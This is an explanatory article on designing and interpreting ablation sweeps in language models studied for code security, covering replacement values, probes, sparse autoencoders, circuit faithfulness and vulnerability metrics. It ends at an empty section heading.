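# Ablation experiments on code security in language models: how sweeps are designed and interpreted

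## The behaviours under test and the model parts that can be removed

An ablation experiment removes part of a trained language model and measures how its output changes. Code security researchers use these experiments to find which parts of a model cause it to recognise or write unsafe code. The method comes from mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks.

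A pair of Python lines shows the kind of code at issue. Both look up a customer's orders in a database.

```python
db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE owner = '" + user + "' AND item = '" + item + "'")

db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE owner = ? AND item = ?", (user, item))
```

The first line builds its query, a command in the database language SQL, by joining strings. This works when a customer types `lamp`, but typing `lamp' OR 'a'='a` closes the quotation mark early and adds a condition that is always true, so the database returns everybody's orders. This is SQL injection. The second line is a parameterised query. Its question marks are placeholders, and the database receives the typed text separately, as data. MITRE's *CWE-89* describes the attack with almost the same string and recommends parameterised queries against it. The number comes from the Common Weakness Enumeration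 (CWE), a community-developed list of types of software weakness. Another entry, CWE-22, is path traversal, where an attacker reaches files outside the intended folder.

Both lines pass a test that searches for a lamp. Vulnerabilities often occur in valid code that does its job, as *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) points out, so functional tests tend to miss them. Pairs like this one are also useful in experiments because the two programs do the same work and differ in only a few characters, which leaves few explanations for a difference in how a model handles them. However, a model could still respond to the question marks without understanding what they prevent.

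### Judging code and writing code

Papers use "code security" for two behaviours. In one, the model receives finished code and classifies it as vulnerable or safe. In the other, the model writes a program for a given task, and a separate detector or test checks whether the program is secure. A model can label the first line above as dangerous and still write it when a user asks for an order search.

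Vulnerability detection and secure code generation have largely separate literatures. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) surveyed the 2025 papers from leading software engineering venues. The detection papers mostly used C and C++, where memory errors are common, while the generation papers mostly used Python. The mix of CWEs also differed. A finding about "code security" from either literature is therefore evidence about particular programming languages and weaknesses.

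Some evidence suggests that a model can write insecure code and still recognise the vulnerabilities when it reviews that code. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) took 89 programs that five models had written and a formal solver had proved vulnerable, and asked each model to review its own. The models flagged 70 of them. This evidence is weak because the review set held no safe programs, so a model that called everything vulnerable would have scored perfectly. Blain and Noiseux also founded the company whose tool did the checking, and the models, including GPT-4o, are now old.

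Newer agents still write insecure code. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026), the best of six frontier coding agents wrote code that was both functional and secure on only 25% of 450 tasks, although most of the agents' code worked. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) reports that models have meanwhile become better at finding previously unknown vulnerabilities, even in code that human experts had already searched.

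A model part that matters for labelling code may be irrelevant to writing it. Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann (2026), in *Dissecting the Black Box*, removed parts of Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, while it labelled C and C++ functions. Yan and Yao (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, studied code writing, using Python and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Because these experiments differ in behaviour, language and model, results that point to different layers would not contradict each other.

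### From tokens to a next-token prediction

Both models are transformers, which take a piece of text and assign a probability to every possible next token. Tokens are the units into which software splits text, such as a short word, a fragment of a longer one, a bracket or a quotation mark. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers with 2,304 entries in Gemma-2-2b and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B. Training determines how the model turns tokens into these numbers, and no programmer assigns a meaning to any entry.

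From then on every token position has a running vector, the residual stream, which passes through the model's layers in order. Gemma-2-2b has 26 layers and Llama-3.1-8B has 32. A layer reads the vector, computes an update and adds it on. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write out what follows from this. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the vector *h* after layer ℓ is the starting vector plus everything that the layers have written so far:

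$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{attention output}_k + \text{MLP output}_k\right)$$

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for each token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A program of 300 tokens takes 300 rounds, whereas a verdict of "vulnerable" or "safe" may take only one.

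Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head assigns weights to the current and earlier positions, takes a weighted average of what it reads there, and adds the result to the stream. For example, when a model has just written `item =` inside a query, the next token may depend on facts from much earlier in the file, such as that `item` came from a customer or that the other queries use question marks. Only attention can bring those facts forward. Gemma-2-2b has 8 heads in each layer, 208 in total, and Llama-3.1-8B has 32 in each layer, 1,024 in total.

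The other term comes from the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on one position at a time and consists of neurons. Each neuron compares the incoming vector with a pattern of its own and produces a single number, its activation. The larger the activation, the more of the neuron's own output vector goes into the stream. (The word "activations", in the plural, also covers all the numbers that a model computes while it runs, including the residual stream.)

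Each head and neuron adds its own term to a sum, so a researcher can remove one term and leave the other components in place. The removal changes the vector that later layers receive, which changes their outputs too. An ablation therefore measures the combined effect of losing the component's contribution and of the changes this causes downstream.

### Directions, features and probes

A single neuron rarely represents one nameable concept, and many neurons respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. One proposed explanation, called superposition, is that models represent more concepts in a vector than the vector has entries, so concepts have to share neurons.

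For this reason researchers also look for directions. A direction is a unit vector in the space of activations, which assigns a fixed weight to each entry. Projecting the residual stream onto it gives one number that measures how strongly a concept is present. A common way to find a candidate direction is to average a model's activations over safe programs and subtract the average over vulnerable ones. Researchers have to test whether a given concept has a direction at all. Barez and colleagues treat the idea that concepts correspond to directions as a useful approximation with known counterexamples.

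A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds many directions at once, without anyone naming a concept beforehand. It is a separate network that researchers train on the activations at one place in the model. It learns to rebuild each activation vector as a sum of entries from a large dictionary, and a penalty during training keeps the number of active entries low. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) gives the usual dictionary size as 16 to 128 times the width of the model's vector. For Llama-3.1-8B, that would be about 65,000 to 524,000 entries.

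Each dictionary entry is a feature. It has an activation, which measures how much of the feature the current vector contains, and a direction that it adds to the rebuilt vector. (Some authors use "feature" more loosely, for any internal structure that corresponds to a concept.) One feature might be active mainly on SQL queries built from joined strings. Researchers would learn this by reading the code that activates it most. The rebuilt vector is never exact, so experiments on features also have to account for what the dictionary missed.

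A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. Wiryadi (2026), in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, fitted one to each of five models, using pairs of vulnerable and fixed Python functions. Most probes are linear because, as *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say* (2026) explains, a linear probe succeeds only if the information lies along a direction. If it fails, the likely cause is how the model arranges the information, although too little training data would also hurt it. Probing does not change the model. A successful probe shows that information is available, but the model may never use it.

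### Ablation as a causal test

An ablation replaces the output of one part of the model with a value that carries no information about the current input, such as zero, and lets the rest of the model run. Suppose a prompt ends at `WHERE item =`. The intact model gives some probability to a question mark and some to a quotation mark. The researcher ablates one head, runs the same prompt and compares the two sets of probabilities. Both runs use the same prompt and weights, and randomness enters only when the software samples a token, so any real difference in the probabilities comes from ablating the head.

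Zhang and colleagues rate interventions such as ablation as strong causal evidence and probing as weak, but warn that interventions require a lot of computation and can introduce artefacts.

How to interpret the difference depends on whether the claim is that the head is necessary for the behaviour or sufficient for it. A part is necessary if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if supplying it produces the behaviour. Ablation tests necessity, because researchers remove a part and check whether the behaviour survives. Steering mostly tests sufficiency, because it adds a direction to the activations to push the behaviour one way, for example towards parameterised queries. However, researchers can also steer against a concept, which comes close to removing it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, limits both inferences to the inputs tested and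 notes that either intervention can put a model into states that it does not reach in normal use.

Steering can succeed without revealing how the model normally works. If adding a direction makes question marks appear, the direction is enough to produce them, but the unmodified model may produce them in another way. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) discusses a documented case in which an edit changed a model's answer through a pathway that had been dormant until then. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) objects on similar grounds to papers that change a behaviour by intervening on some set of parts and then call that set the mechanism, since intervening on other sets might have worked just as well.

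Ablation can overstate or understate a part's importance. Models often have redundant pathways, so a part that the model uses can look dispensable because another takes over when it is removed. The removal may also be incomplete. *Position* (2026), which audits causal claims in interpretability papers, reports that these papers commonly assume, without saying so, that an ablation removes everything the model represents about a concept. If the model encodes information about a vulnerability along two directions, deleting only one may not change its behaviour.

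Researchers can mistake general damage for a specific effect. A model that has lost a whole layer may fail to recognise SQL injection because it can no longer process code at all. A drop in performance after ablation is therefore weak evidence of a specific effect until the researcher has compared it with the effect of removing other parts of similar size.

*Causality is Key* sets a stricter standard than most studies meet. It treats necessity as a claim about a particular input, namely that the output would have been different without these parts. An average over a test set can hide whether that is true. Researchers can test this in a neural network by rerunning the exact input with the parts removed, provided the study reports individual cases and says what it held fixed.

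Machine-learning papers also use "ablation" in an older and broader sense, for dropping or swapping a design choice to see how much it contributed, which often means retraining the model. The "ablation study" in *GoodVibe* (2026), which fine-tunes a small set of neurons for secure coding, repeats the training with neurons chosen by a different rule. Blain and Noiseux use the word for adding security instructions to a prompt. Yan and Yao call one variant of their steering method an ablation, and call the removal of attention heads "knockout". Of these procedures, only the knockout removes an internal part from a finished model.

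### What a sweep varies

An ablation tests one part of a model, or one group of parts. An ablation sweep is a series of ablations in which only one thing changes between runs, usually the location, the number of parts ablated or the strength of the ablation.

Sweeps over location are the most common. Al Atiiq and colleagues targeted layers 6, 7, 10 and 11. Yan and Yao silenced heads one at a time. For each CWE, they tested only the 256 heads, out of 1,024, from which a probe could best predict whether code was safe. Testing fewer heads saves computing because each ablation requires running the model on every test item. With 100 pairs of programs, 256 heads require 51,200 runs. However, the sweep doesn't measure the effect of silencing any of the other 768 heads.

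Varying the number of parts removed together helps reveal redundancy. If two heads can substitute for each other, removing either one alone may have no effect, while removing both may have a large one. Testing every combination is impractical, since 1,024 heads form 523,776 pairs and even more triples. Researchers instead rank the parts by some score and remove the top few, then progressively more. The results therefore depend on the ranking, and a poor one can make a behaviour look spread across the whole model when removing a few heads missing from the top of the list would have been enough to break it.

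Strength is the least used of the three in ablation experiments. The researcher multiplies a part's output by a factor between one, which leaves it unchanged, and zero, which removes it. Steering studies vary strength routinely. Yan and Yao steered between 16 and 128 heads at strengths from 1 to 10, where one unit moves an activation by roughly one standard deviation. Steering curves have to be read differently from ablation curves, because removal is complete at zero, while steering strength has no natural upper limit and can rise until the model stops producing working code.

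## Ways to remove a component

To remove a head from a transformer, the researcher has to replace its output with some other value, because later layers take in a sum that includes that output, as *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out. Zero is the obvious choice, but the researcher can also use the head's average output or its output on another prompt. The choice affects what the experiment measures and can change whether the head appears to matter.

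### Four replacement values

Let *a*(*x*) be the vector that a component adds to the residual stream on input *x*, and let *ã* be the vector that replaces it.

Zero ablation sets *ã* = 0 to test what the model does when the component contributes nothing. It needs no data beyond the test set. However, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) cautions that zero is arbitrary, because there is no reason to expect it to be a component's neutral state.

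Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a reference dataset of *N* inputs:

$$\tilde{a} = \mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a(x_i)$$

Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over many inputs. This tests whether the model needs the output to vary from one input to the next. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call it slightly more principled than setting the output to zero.

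The effect of replacing a component's output with its average depends on the dataset used to compute that average. Suppose the dataset contains unfinished Python programs that search a database for orders, half of which lead to a question mark and half to a quotation mark. The average keeps what these prompts share, such as being Python and containing a database query, and loses what differs between them. An average over ordinary web text would lose most of the shared information too. An average over only safe programs would be typical of safe code, so inserting it could push the model towards treating every program as safe, which is closer to steering than to ablation.

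Mean ablation is also harder when prompts vary in length. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, computed a separate mean for each token position from 20,000 prompts. At positions that only the longest prompt reached, the "mean" would have been that prompt's own output, so they pooled the later positions. Programs vary in length far more than the short template sentences in that study. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), which studied heads involved in mathematical reasoning, used zero ablation partly because its prompts varied too much to build a good reference set. In a pilot test with mean ablation, ablating either of two different sets of five heads lowered the score from about 60 to about 50. The reference set may have caused this result, but the two sets of heads may also have mattered equally.

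Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its output on another input *x′*, chosen at random, so *ã* = *a*(*x′*). The component actually produces this value, but it carries information about *x′*. If the model is judging a safe program and *x′* is a vulnerable one, resampling adds evidence for the wrong verdict as well as removing evidence for the right one.

Many researchers therefore choose a matched prompt for *x′*, differing from *x* in one respect, as Heimersheim and Nanda recommend. To find where a model stores the landmark in "The Colosseum is in", they would insert activations from "The Louvre is in", which leaves the language and the type of question unchanged. For SQL injection, the matched prompts could be two programs that differ only in how they build a query. Because matched prompts share most of their text, the inserted value carries information about the current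 input, so Li and Janson call this a partial ablation.

Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson introduced, inserts the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_{a}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\,\mathcal{L}\big(M(x; a),\, M(x)\big)\right]$$

Here *M*(*x*) is the intact model's prediction, *M*(*x*; *a*) is its prediction with the component's output fixed at *a*, and the loss 𝓛 measures how far apart the two are. The method measures how well the model could do without any information from this component. There is no formula for *a*\*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it with gradient descent.

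No replacement that is independent of the input does less damage on average than the best constant. A random replacement does the average damage of the constants it might insert, which cannot be lower than the damage from the best of them. If the rest of the model responds linearly to the component and the loss is squared distance, the best constant is the component's mean output. Transformers are far from linear, so the best constant usually differs from the mean.

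Optimal ablation can also hide damage, because it fits the constant to a particular set of prompts. If every prompt in the set leads to a question mark, a constant that pushes the model towards question marks will score well whatever the component does. A test set for code security therefore needs prompts that lead to each outcome. Li and Janson also concede that their constants may activate mechanisms that the model did not previously use for the task.

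### A constant that later layers expect

A small made-up example shows how zeroing and mean ablation can give opposite results. Suppose a head adds a single number to the stream, and a later layer uses it to choose between a question mark and a quotation mark:

$$\text{score} = \text{head output} + \text{other evidence} - 10$$

A positive score produces a question mark, and a negative score produces a quotation mark. The head's output stayed close to 10 throughout training, so the later layer learned to subtract 10.

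| Prompt | Head output | Other evidence | Score, intact | Score, head zeroed | Score, head at its mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8 | +2 | 1.8 | −8 | 2 |
| 2 | 10.1 | −2 | −1.9 | −12 | −2 |
| 3 | 10.2 | +3 | 3.2 | −7 | 3 |
| 4 | 9.9 | −3 | −3.1 | −13 | −3 |

Zeroing the head makes every score negative, so the model writes a quotation mark on prompts 1 and 3 as well. Setting the head to its mean of 10 changes each score by at most 0.2 and doesn't change any of the model's choices.

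*Thinking Sparks!* explains such disagreements by splitting the output as *a*(*x*) = μ + δ(*x*), where μ is the average and δ(*x*) is the deviation on a particular input. Mean ablation removes only δ, while zero ablation removes μ as well. In the example, δ is never larger than 0.2, but after zero ablation the later layer still subtracts the 10 that the head no longer supplies. A researcher who only zeroed the head might conclude that it detects when a query needs a placeholder, although the model needs the head only for a constant and the head contributes almost nothing to that decision.

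*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that a few entries in the residual stream are thousands of times larger than the typical entry and nearly constant across inputs. In LLaMA2-7B, setting four of them to zero cut average accuracy on five benchmarks from 68.95% to 36.75%, while setting them to their means left it at 68.94%.

*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on more models, measuring perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text. In Gemma-2-2b, which Al Atiiq and colleagues used for their detection experiments, zeroing these entries raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 8.05 to 101.73, while replacing them with their mean left it at 8.05. In Llama-3.2-1B, zeroing raised it from 9.07 to about 6,249, but in Phi-4 it rose only from 6.08 to 6.23. Owen and colleagues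 found no clear sign that predicts which models are vulnerable.

### Damage from unfamiliar activations

In the made-up example, zeroing gives the later layer an input unlike any it received in training. Researchers call such activations off-distribution. The resulting errors may come more from the unusual inserted value than from the loss of information.

Li and Janson divide the damage from an ablation into deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of the component's information about the current input, which is what the researcher wants to measure. Spoofing is the effect of whatever the replacement conveys instead. The replacement may make the model treat the input as a different one, or it may conflict with the other components and produce a state that no training input produced. Optimal ablation is meant to minimize spoofing, though sometimes every available constant will cause a little.

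Mean and resample ablation can also produce unfamiliar activations. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric reason in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a model's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc, about 1.41 from the centre, even though each coordinate is within its natural range. They measured three common types of intervention, including the use of SAE reconstructions, and found that all three shifted activations away from the natural ones.

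Shifting activations away from their usual distribution does not always distort the result. Grant and colleagues call a shift harmless when later layers respond as they would have without it, and pernicious when it activates pathways that are normally dormant. Li and Janson argue that almost any intervention creates an unnatural combination of activations, because the neurons in a layer nearly determine one another's values. If they are right, researchers cannot entirely avoid off-distribution states and have to check whether a given one distorts the result. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) builds cases with known answers to test methods for detecting harmful shifts.

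### How far the methods disagree

Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small by ablating each of its 144 heads and 12 MLP layers separately. They used indirect object identification, a standard interpretability task in which the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". The table shows the average damage from each method, measured as the divergence from the intact model's predictions, and the method's rank correlation with matched-prompt ablation, which is 1 if both methods rank the components in the same order of importance.

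| Replacement | Average damage | Rank correlation with matched prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 0.828 |
| Matched prompt | 0.0296 | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 0.907 |

For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% of the damage of zeroing, 33.0% of the damage of mean ablation and 17.7% of the damage of resampling. Li and Janson attribute the other methods' extra damage to spoofing, since a constant that reveals nothing about the input did so much less. Optimal ablation has the lowest damage by design, so the correlations are more informative than these percentages. Zeroing ranks the components quite differently from the other methods, which matters because a sweep's main result is often a ranking. However, matched prompts are only a point of comparison, and nobody knows the true ranking.

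In a 2026 experiment on Gemma-2-2b, the choice of ablation method reversed a conclusion. An independent researcher trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 12 and found a feature that was active on the second occurrence of a repeated word or phrase. Zeroing head 3 in that layer cut the feature's activation by 57%, which suggested that the head drives the feature. Replacing the head's output with its mean instead raised the activation by 7%. The 57% drop therefore more likely came from removing the head's constant output, or from zero being an unusual value, than from removing the part of the output that varies with the input. The two methods agreed on a different feature, whose activation fell by about 30% when head 6 was ablated. The experiment covered one layer of one model, used artificial word sequences and did not test resampling.

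Other studies report closer agreement between zeroing and mean ablation. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed five heads from Llama-3.1-8B that it had identified as important for mathematics. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell by 40.6 points with zeroing and 36.3 with mean ablation. *Beyond Importance* (2026) found that both methods ranked the same part of GPT-2 small first on a factual recall task, though the size of the effect depended on the method.

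Zero and mean ablation sometimes give similar results because the mean is close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the two methods on individual units that respond to grammar. The performance drops correlated at 0.988 or higher in five model families, including Llama and Mistral, but at 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. In the five families, the mean was within about 0.0001 of zero, so both methods inserted almost the same number. The study used one mean for all the units in a model, which can be near zero even when individual units have means far from zero. The high correlations therefore do not show that zeroing is safe for a particular head.

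Whether components are ablated singly or jointly can matter more than the value that replaces them. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looked for backup heads, which take over when other heads fail, in GPT-2 small. It scored each method on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Ablating heads one at a time ranked the backups poorly with every replacement, scoring from 0.603 with zeros to 0.753 with means. A ranking based on ablating heads jointly scored at least 0.941 with all four replacements tested.

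### Testing a circuit by removing everything else

The choice of method has larger effects when researchers test a proposed circuit, a set of components thought to carry out a task together. They keep the circuit, ablate the rest of the model and measure how much of the behaviour remains, which they call faithfulness.

In *Through the Looking Glass*, zero, mean and resample ablation gave results within seven points of one another when used to remove the parts identified as necessary for a prediction. When the paper instead kept only those parts and ablated everything else, the prediction survived in 33% of cases with zero ablation and 3% with resample ablation. The 33% overstates how well those parts produce the prediction on their own, because zeroing everything else also removes components that suppressed it.

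Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested three published circuits. The circuit for indirect object identification had a reported faithfulness of 87% under mean ablation. Resampling gave lower scores, and so did ablating at every token position instead of only the positions outside the circuit's description. Ablating individual connections between components, instead of whole components as in the original test, gave a median score well above 100%, which means the isolated circuit favoured the correct name more strongly than the full model did.

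Another of the circuits recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. With the whole model ablated, mean ablation leaves accuracy at about 33%, the same as guessing. Resampling leaves it at 0% because the inserted activations always come from an athlete in a different sport, so they make the model confidently wrong rather than only removing the information it needs to answer.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. They demonstrate this on a tiny transformer compiled from code, so they know exactly what program it runs. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Zeroing the connection destroys this information, so the connection belongs to the circuit, while resampling replaces the information with an identical copy, so the connection can be left out. Both answers are valid. They likewise recommend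 zero ablation for a circuit that should include the decision to output a name, and mean ablation for one that only has to choose the right name.

A precise research question narrows the choice of ablation method but doesn't always settle it. To find everything a model needs to reproduce a behaviour from scratch, a researcher would use zeros. Mean ablation also requires choosing a dataset, since an average over ordinary text removes much of the context that an average over task prompts would keep. The choice between mean and resample ablation also remains open, because a resampled value, unlike a mean, pushes the model towards one particular wrong answer.

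For code security, the two questions could be which components choose the placeholder once a model is writing a query, and which components it needs to write the query at all. Matched prompts or a mean over similar queries suit the first question, and zeroing is closer to the second. The removal method also affects how well tools that automatically search for important components perform. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) found that several of these tools do well when tested with matched prompts but much worse under zeroing.

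### Removing a direction or a feature

The same choices arise for a direction. Let *h* be the residual stream at one position and *w* the direction. Projection subtracts the part of *h* that lies along *w*, whose size is the dot product *h·w*:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot w)\,w$$

For example, let *h* = (2, 1) and *w* = (0.6, 0.8). Then *h·w* = 2, so *h′* = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). The dot product of *h′* and *w* is zero, and everything at right angles to *w* is unchanged. Researchers use projection to test whether the later layers depend on the stream's component along *w*. They use iterative nullspace projection to remove several directions in succession.

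This is a zero ablation of one coordinate, so it can also delete a constant that later layers expect. The mean version puts the average back:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot w)\,w + (\mu \cdot w)\,w$$

Here μ is the average residual stream over the reference set. Li and Janson use this form in one of their experiments.

Projection at one layer removes only what earlier layers have written. A later layer may write along *w* again. Weight orthogonalisation prevents this by editing the model itself. For every weight matrix *W* whose output goes into the residual stream, the researcher substitutes

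$$W' = W - w\,(w^{\top} W)$$

The new matrix's output has no component along *w*, whatever its input. The edit has to cover the matrices that turn tokens into vectors, those in the attention and MLP parts of every layer, and any constants that these add. Some models need an adjustment. Gemma-2-2b, for instance, rescales the outputs of its attention and MLP parts before adding them to the stream, which can reintroduce the direction. Weight orthogonalisation tests whether the model can still show the behaviour if nothing writes this direction. This is broader than projection at one layer, so a failure gives less information about where the model uses the direction.

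For an SAE feature, the researcher subtracts the feature's own contribution:

$$h' = h - f\,d$$

Subtracting *f d* from the original vector *h*, where *f* is the feature's activation and *d* is its direction, removes the feature but keeps the SAE's reconstruction error. Passing the later layers the SAE's reconstruction without the feature discards the error too, so any damage could come from losing information that the dictionary missed.

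Subtracting a feature also differs from projecting out its direction, because the directions in a dictionary overlap. Suppose *d* has length one, *f* is 3 and *h·d* is 5, with other features contributing the remaining 2. Subtraction leaves that 2 in place. Projection also removes this part of the other features, so it tests the effect of everything the stream holds along *d* rather than the effect of one dictionary entry.

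### Where the edit applies

An ablation also has to specify which token positions it changes. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) zeroes its chosen heads at every position. Li and Janson do not zero components at the first position, because it holds the same padding token in every prompt and so cannot carry information about the input. Models also tend to keep large constants there. In LLaMA2-7B, Sun and colleagues found these massive activations at the starting token and at the first full stop or line break. A program has a line break early on, so zeroing the residual stream at every position would destroy these constants in code as well.

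A model asked to judge code produces its verdict at the last position of the prompt. Ablating a head only at that position tests whether the head moves evidence there. Ablating it at every position also removes its contributions at earlier positions, where the model processes the code. A head that marks `user` as untrusted input at an early position could therefore look irrelevant when ablated only at the last position but essential when ablated at every position.

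An ablation can cover the prompt, the response, or both. If it covers only the prompt, the ablated component works normally on each new token, although it reads a context that the ablation has changed. If it covers only the response, the prompt positions keep their original vectors, and attention can still carry information forward from them. Removing a direction from the response alone may therefore leave the model with access to what it encoded along that direction in the prompt. The model also chooses the first response token at the last position of the prompt, so an ablation that starts with the response cannot affect that token. If the whole response is a single word such as "vulnerable", the ablation will have no effect.

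Projection and feature subtraction can target any of these positions, but weight orthogonalisation always affects all of them. If an edit makes the model pick a different token during generation, every later prediction depends on different text, so a change near the end of a program may result more from an earlier change in wording than from the ablation itself.

Researchers can limit how an ablation spreads through the layers. Removing a head normally changes both the attention weights of later heads and the content those weights are applied to. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) separates these effects by recording every attention weight in a run of the intact model and reusing those weights in the ablated run, so that only the content changes. In that study, this restricted method and ordinary zeroing gave similar results.

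## Measuring security behaviour before and after an ablation

The right measure of an ablation's effect depends on whether the model judges code or writes it. All of the usual measures are incomplete, and scores on some of them improve when the ablation breaks the model.

### Scoring a verdict

When a model labels code as safe or vulnerable, its overall accuracy can hide opposite behaviours. Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, checked by hand how several vulnerability detectors classified 21 vulnerable and 21 safe programs. CodeQL, a code-scanning tool from GitHub, classified 23 of the 42 correctly, and the language model Llama 3.3-70B classified 21 correctly. CodeQL passed every safe program but caught only 2 of the vulnerable ones, while Llama called all 42 vulnerable. An ablation that switched a model from one of these behaviours to the other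 would barely change its overall accuracy, so researchers need to measure accuracy separately on vulnerable and safe programs.

Accuracy also changes only when a verdict flips. The logit difference picks up smaller shifts. A logit is the score that a model gives a token before it converts the scores into probabilities, and the difference is

$$d = \text{logit}(\text{"vulnerable"}) - \text{logit}(\text{"safe"})$$

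If ablating a head lowers *d* from 2.0 to 0.3 on a vulnerable program, the model still answers "vulnerable", but the probability of that answer, counting only these two answers, falls from 88% to 57%.

An ablation might also add the same amount to *d* for every program. Adding 3 could change every verdict to "vulnerable", even though *d* would still separate vulnerable programs from safe ones as well as before. To cancel such a shift, researchers can subtract the average *d* on safe programs from the average on vulnerable ones. The logit difference also ignores every token except the two answers. If the ablated model gives 99% of its probability to a line break, *d* can still be computed, although the model would almost never give either answer. Researchers can detect this problem by measuring the combined probability of the two answers.

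### Detecting vulnerabilities in generated programs

The usual measure of security in model-written code is the vulnerability rate *V*, the share of generated programs that a detector flags. The detector is often a static analyser, which examines code without running it. CodeQL, for example, converts a program into a database and searches it for known vulnerability patterns.

Studies differ in which findings they count. *The Language of Security* (2026) labels a program vulnerable if CodeQL detects any CWE, while Yan and Yao count only the CWE that the task targets. If an ablation makes a model replace SQL injection with path traversal, the vulnerability rate for all CWEs stays the same, but the rate for SQL injection falls to zero.

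Static analysers are better at detecting dangerous code than at detecting when necessary code is missing. *SPLASH* (2026) points out that a missing permission check often gives them no pattern to match, unlike a query built by joining strings.

Firouzi and Ghafari measured the errors of the analysers CodeQL and Semgrep on 1,080 programs written by GPT-4o. Their reviewers found 39% of the programs vulnerable. CodeQL caught 34% of the vulnerable programs, and 67% of its warnings were correct. Semgrep caught 54%, and 52% of its warnings were correct. Semgrep classed 60% of all the programs as secure, close to the reviewers' 61%, because its misses and false alarms nearly cancelled out, but only 65% of its verdicts on individual programs were correct.

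Errors like these make an ablation's effect look smaller. Semgrep's figures imply that it flagged 54% of vulnerable programs and about 32% of safe ones. If an ablation turned 20 vulnerable programs in every 100 into safe ones, Semgrep would flag only about 4 fewer, since 20 × (0.54 − 0.32) = 4.4. CodeQL would flag about 5 fewer. This assumes that the ablation does not change either detector's error rates, but it might if it changes the style of the code.

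The measured direction of a change can even depend on the analyser. Dai and colleagues tested PromSec, a method that rewrites prompts to get safer code. With DeepSeek-Coder on one benchmark, PromSec made the code less secure according to the analyser Bearer but more secure according to Bandit. CodeQL rated nearly all the code secure even without PromSec, which left almost no room to detect an improvement. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) treats its CodeQL score as a proxy for security, and adds a benchmark that also uses the analyser SonarQube.

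Blain and Noiseux used formal verification, in which a solver searches for a concrete input that triggers a flaw. For example, the C expression `malloc(n * sizeof(int))` requests memory for *n* four-byte integers. If *n* is 2³⁰ + 1, the product is 2³² + 4, which wraps round to 4 in 32-bit arithmetic. The program then reserves 4 bytes for about a billion integers and writes past the end of that memory.

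CodeQL flagged none of the 90 programs that the solver had proved vulnerable. Six tools together, including CodeQL, flagged 2, both because of a different risky function in the same code. The sample included only programs that the company's own tool could prove vulnerable, so it gives little evidence of how often CodeQL misses other flaws. The solver also let *n* take any value, but an earlier check in a full application might rule out values that large.

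Running the code gives more direct evidence. In *Beyond Static Guarantees*, Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026) started with 654 Python files in which neither Bandit nor Semgrep found a problem. A language model identified suspected flaws in 235 of them, and an agent then tried to exploit each flaw in an isolated environment. The agent fully or partly succeeded in 95 files, or 14.5% of the 654. The true share could be higher, because the agent tested only flaws that the model had suspected, or lower, because the agent wrote its own exploits and judged whether they had worked. The files came from collections of deliberately risky code, so the rate would probably differ for ordinary programs.

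Some benchmarks instead supply fixed security tests, which attack the generated program and check the result. Han, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *SecReason*, describe a task in which the model had to build a web address from a trusted domain and a prefix typed by the user. The model's code rejected slashes and empty prefixes but not the `#` character, so a user could type `evil.com#` and send the request to another site. A test with this input catches the flaw, but a test suite covers only the attacks its writers thought of.

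Han and colleagues call a program insecure if it passes the functional tests but fails a security test. Across six open-weight models, the insecure share of working programs ranged from 13% to 36% on one benchmark and from 43% to 61% on another. Because this share leaves out broken programs, an ablation can change it by changing which programs work. If the ablated model fails the harder tasks, and these are also the ones more likely to lead to insecure code, the share falls even though the model writes the remaining programs exactly as before.

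### Comparing two fixed programs

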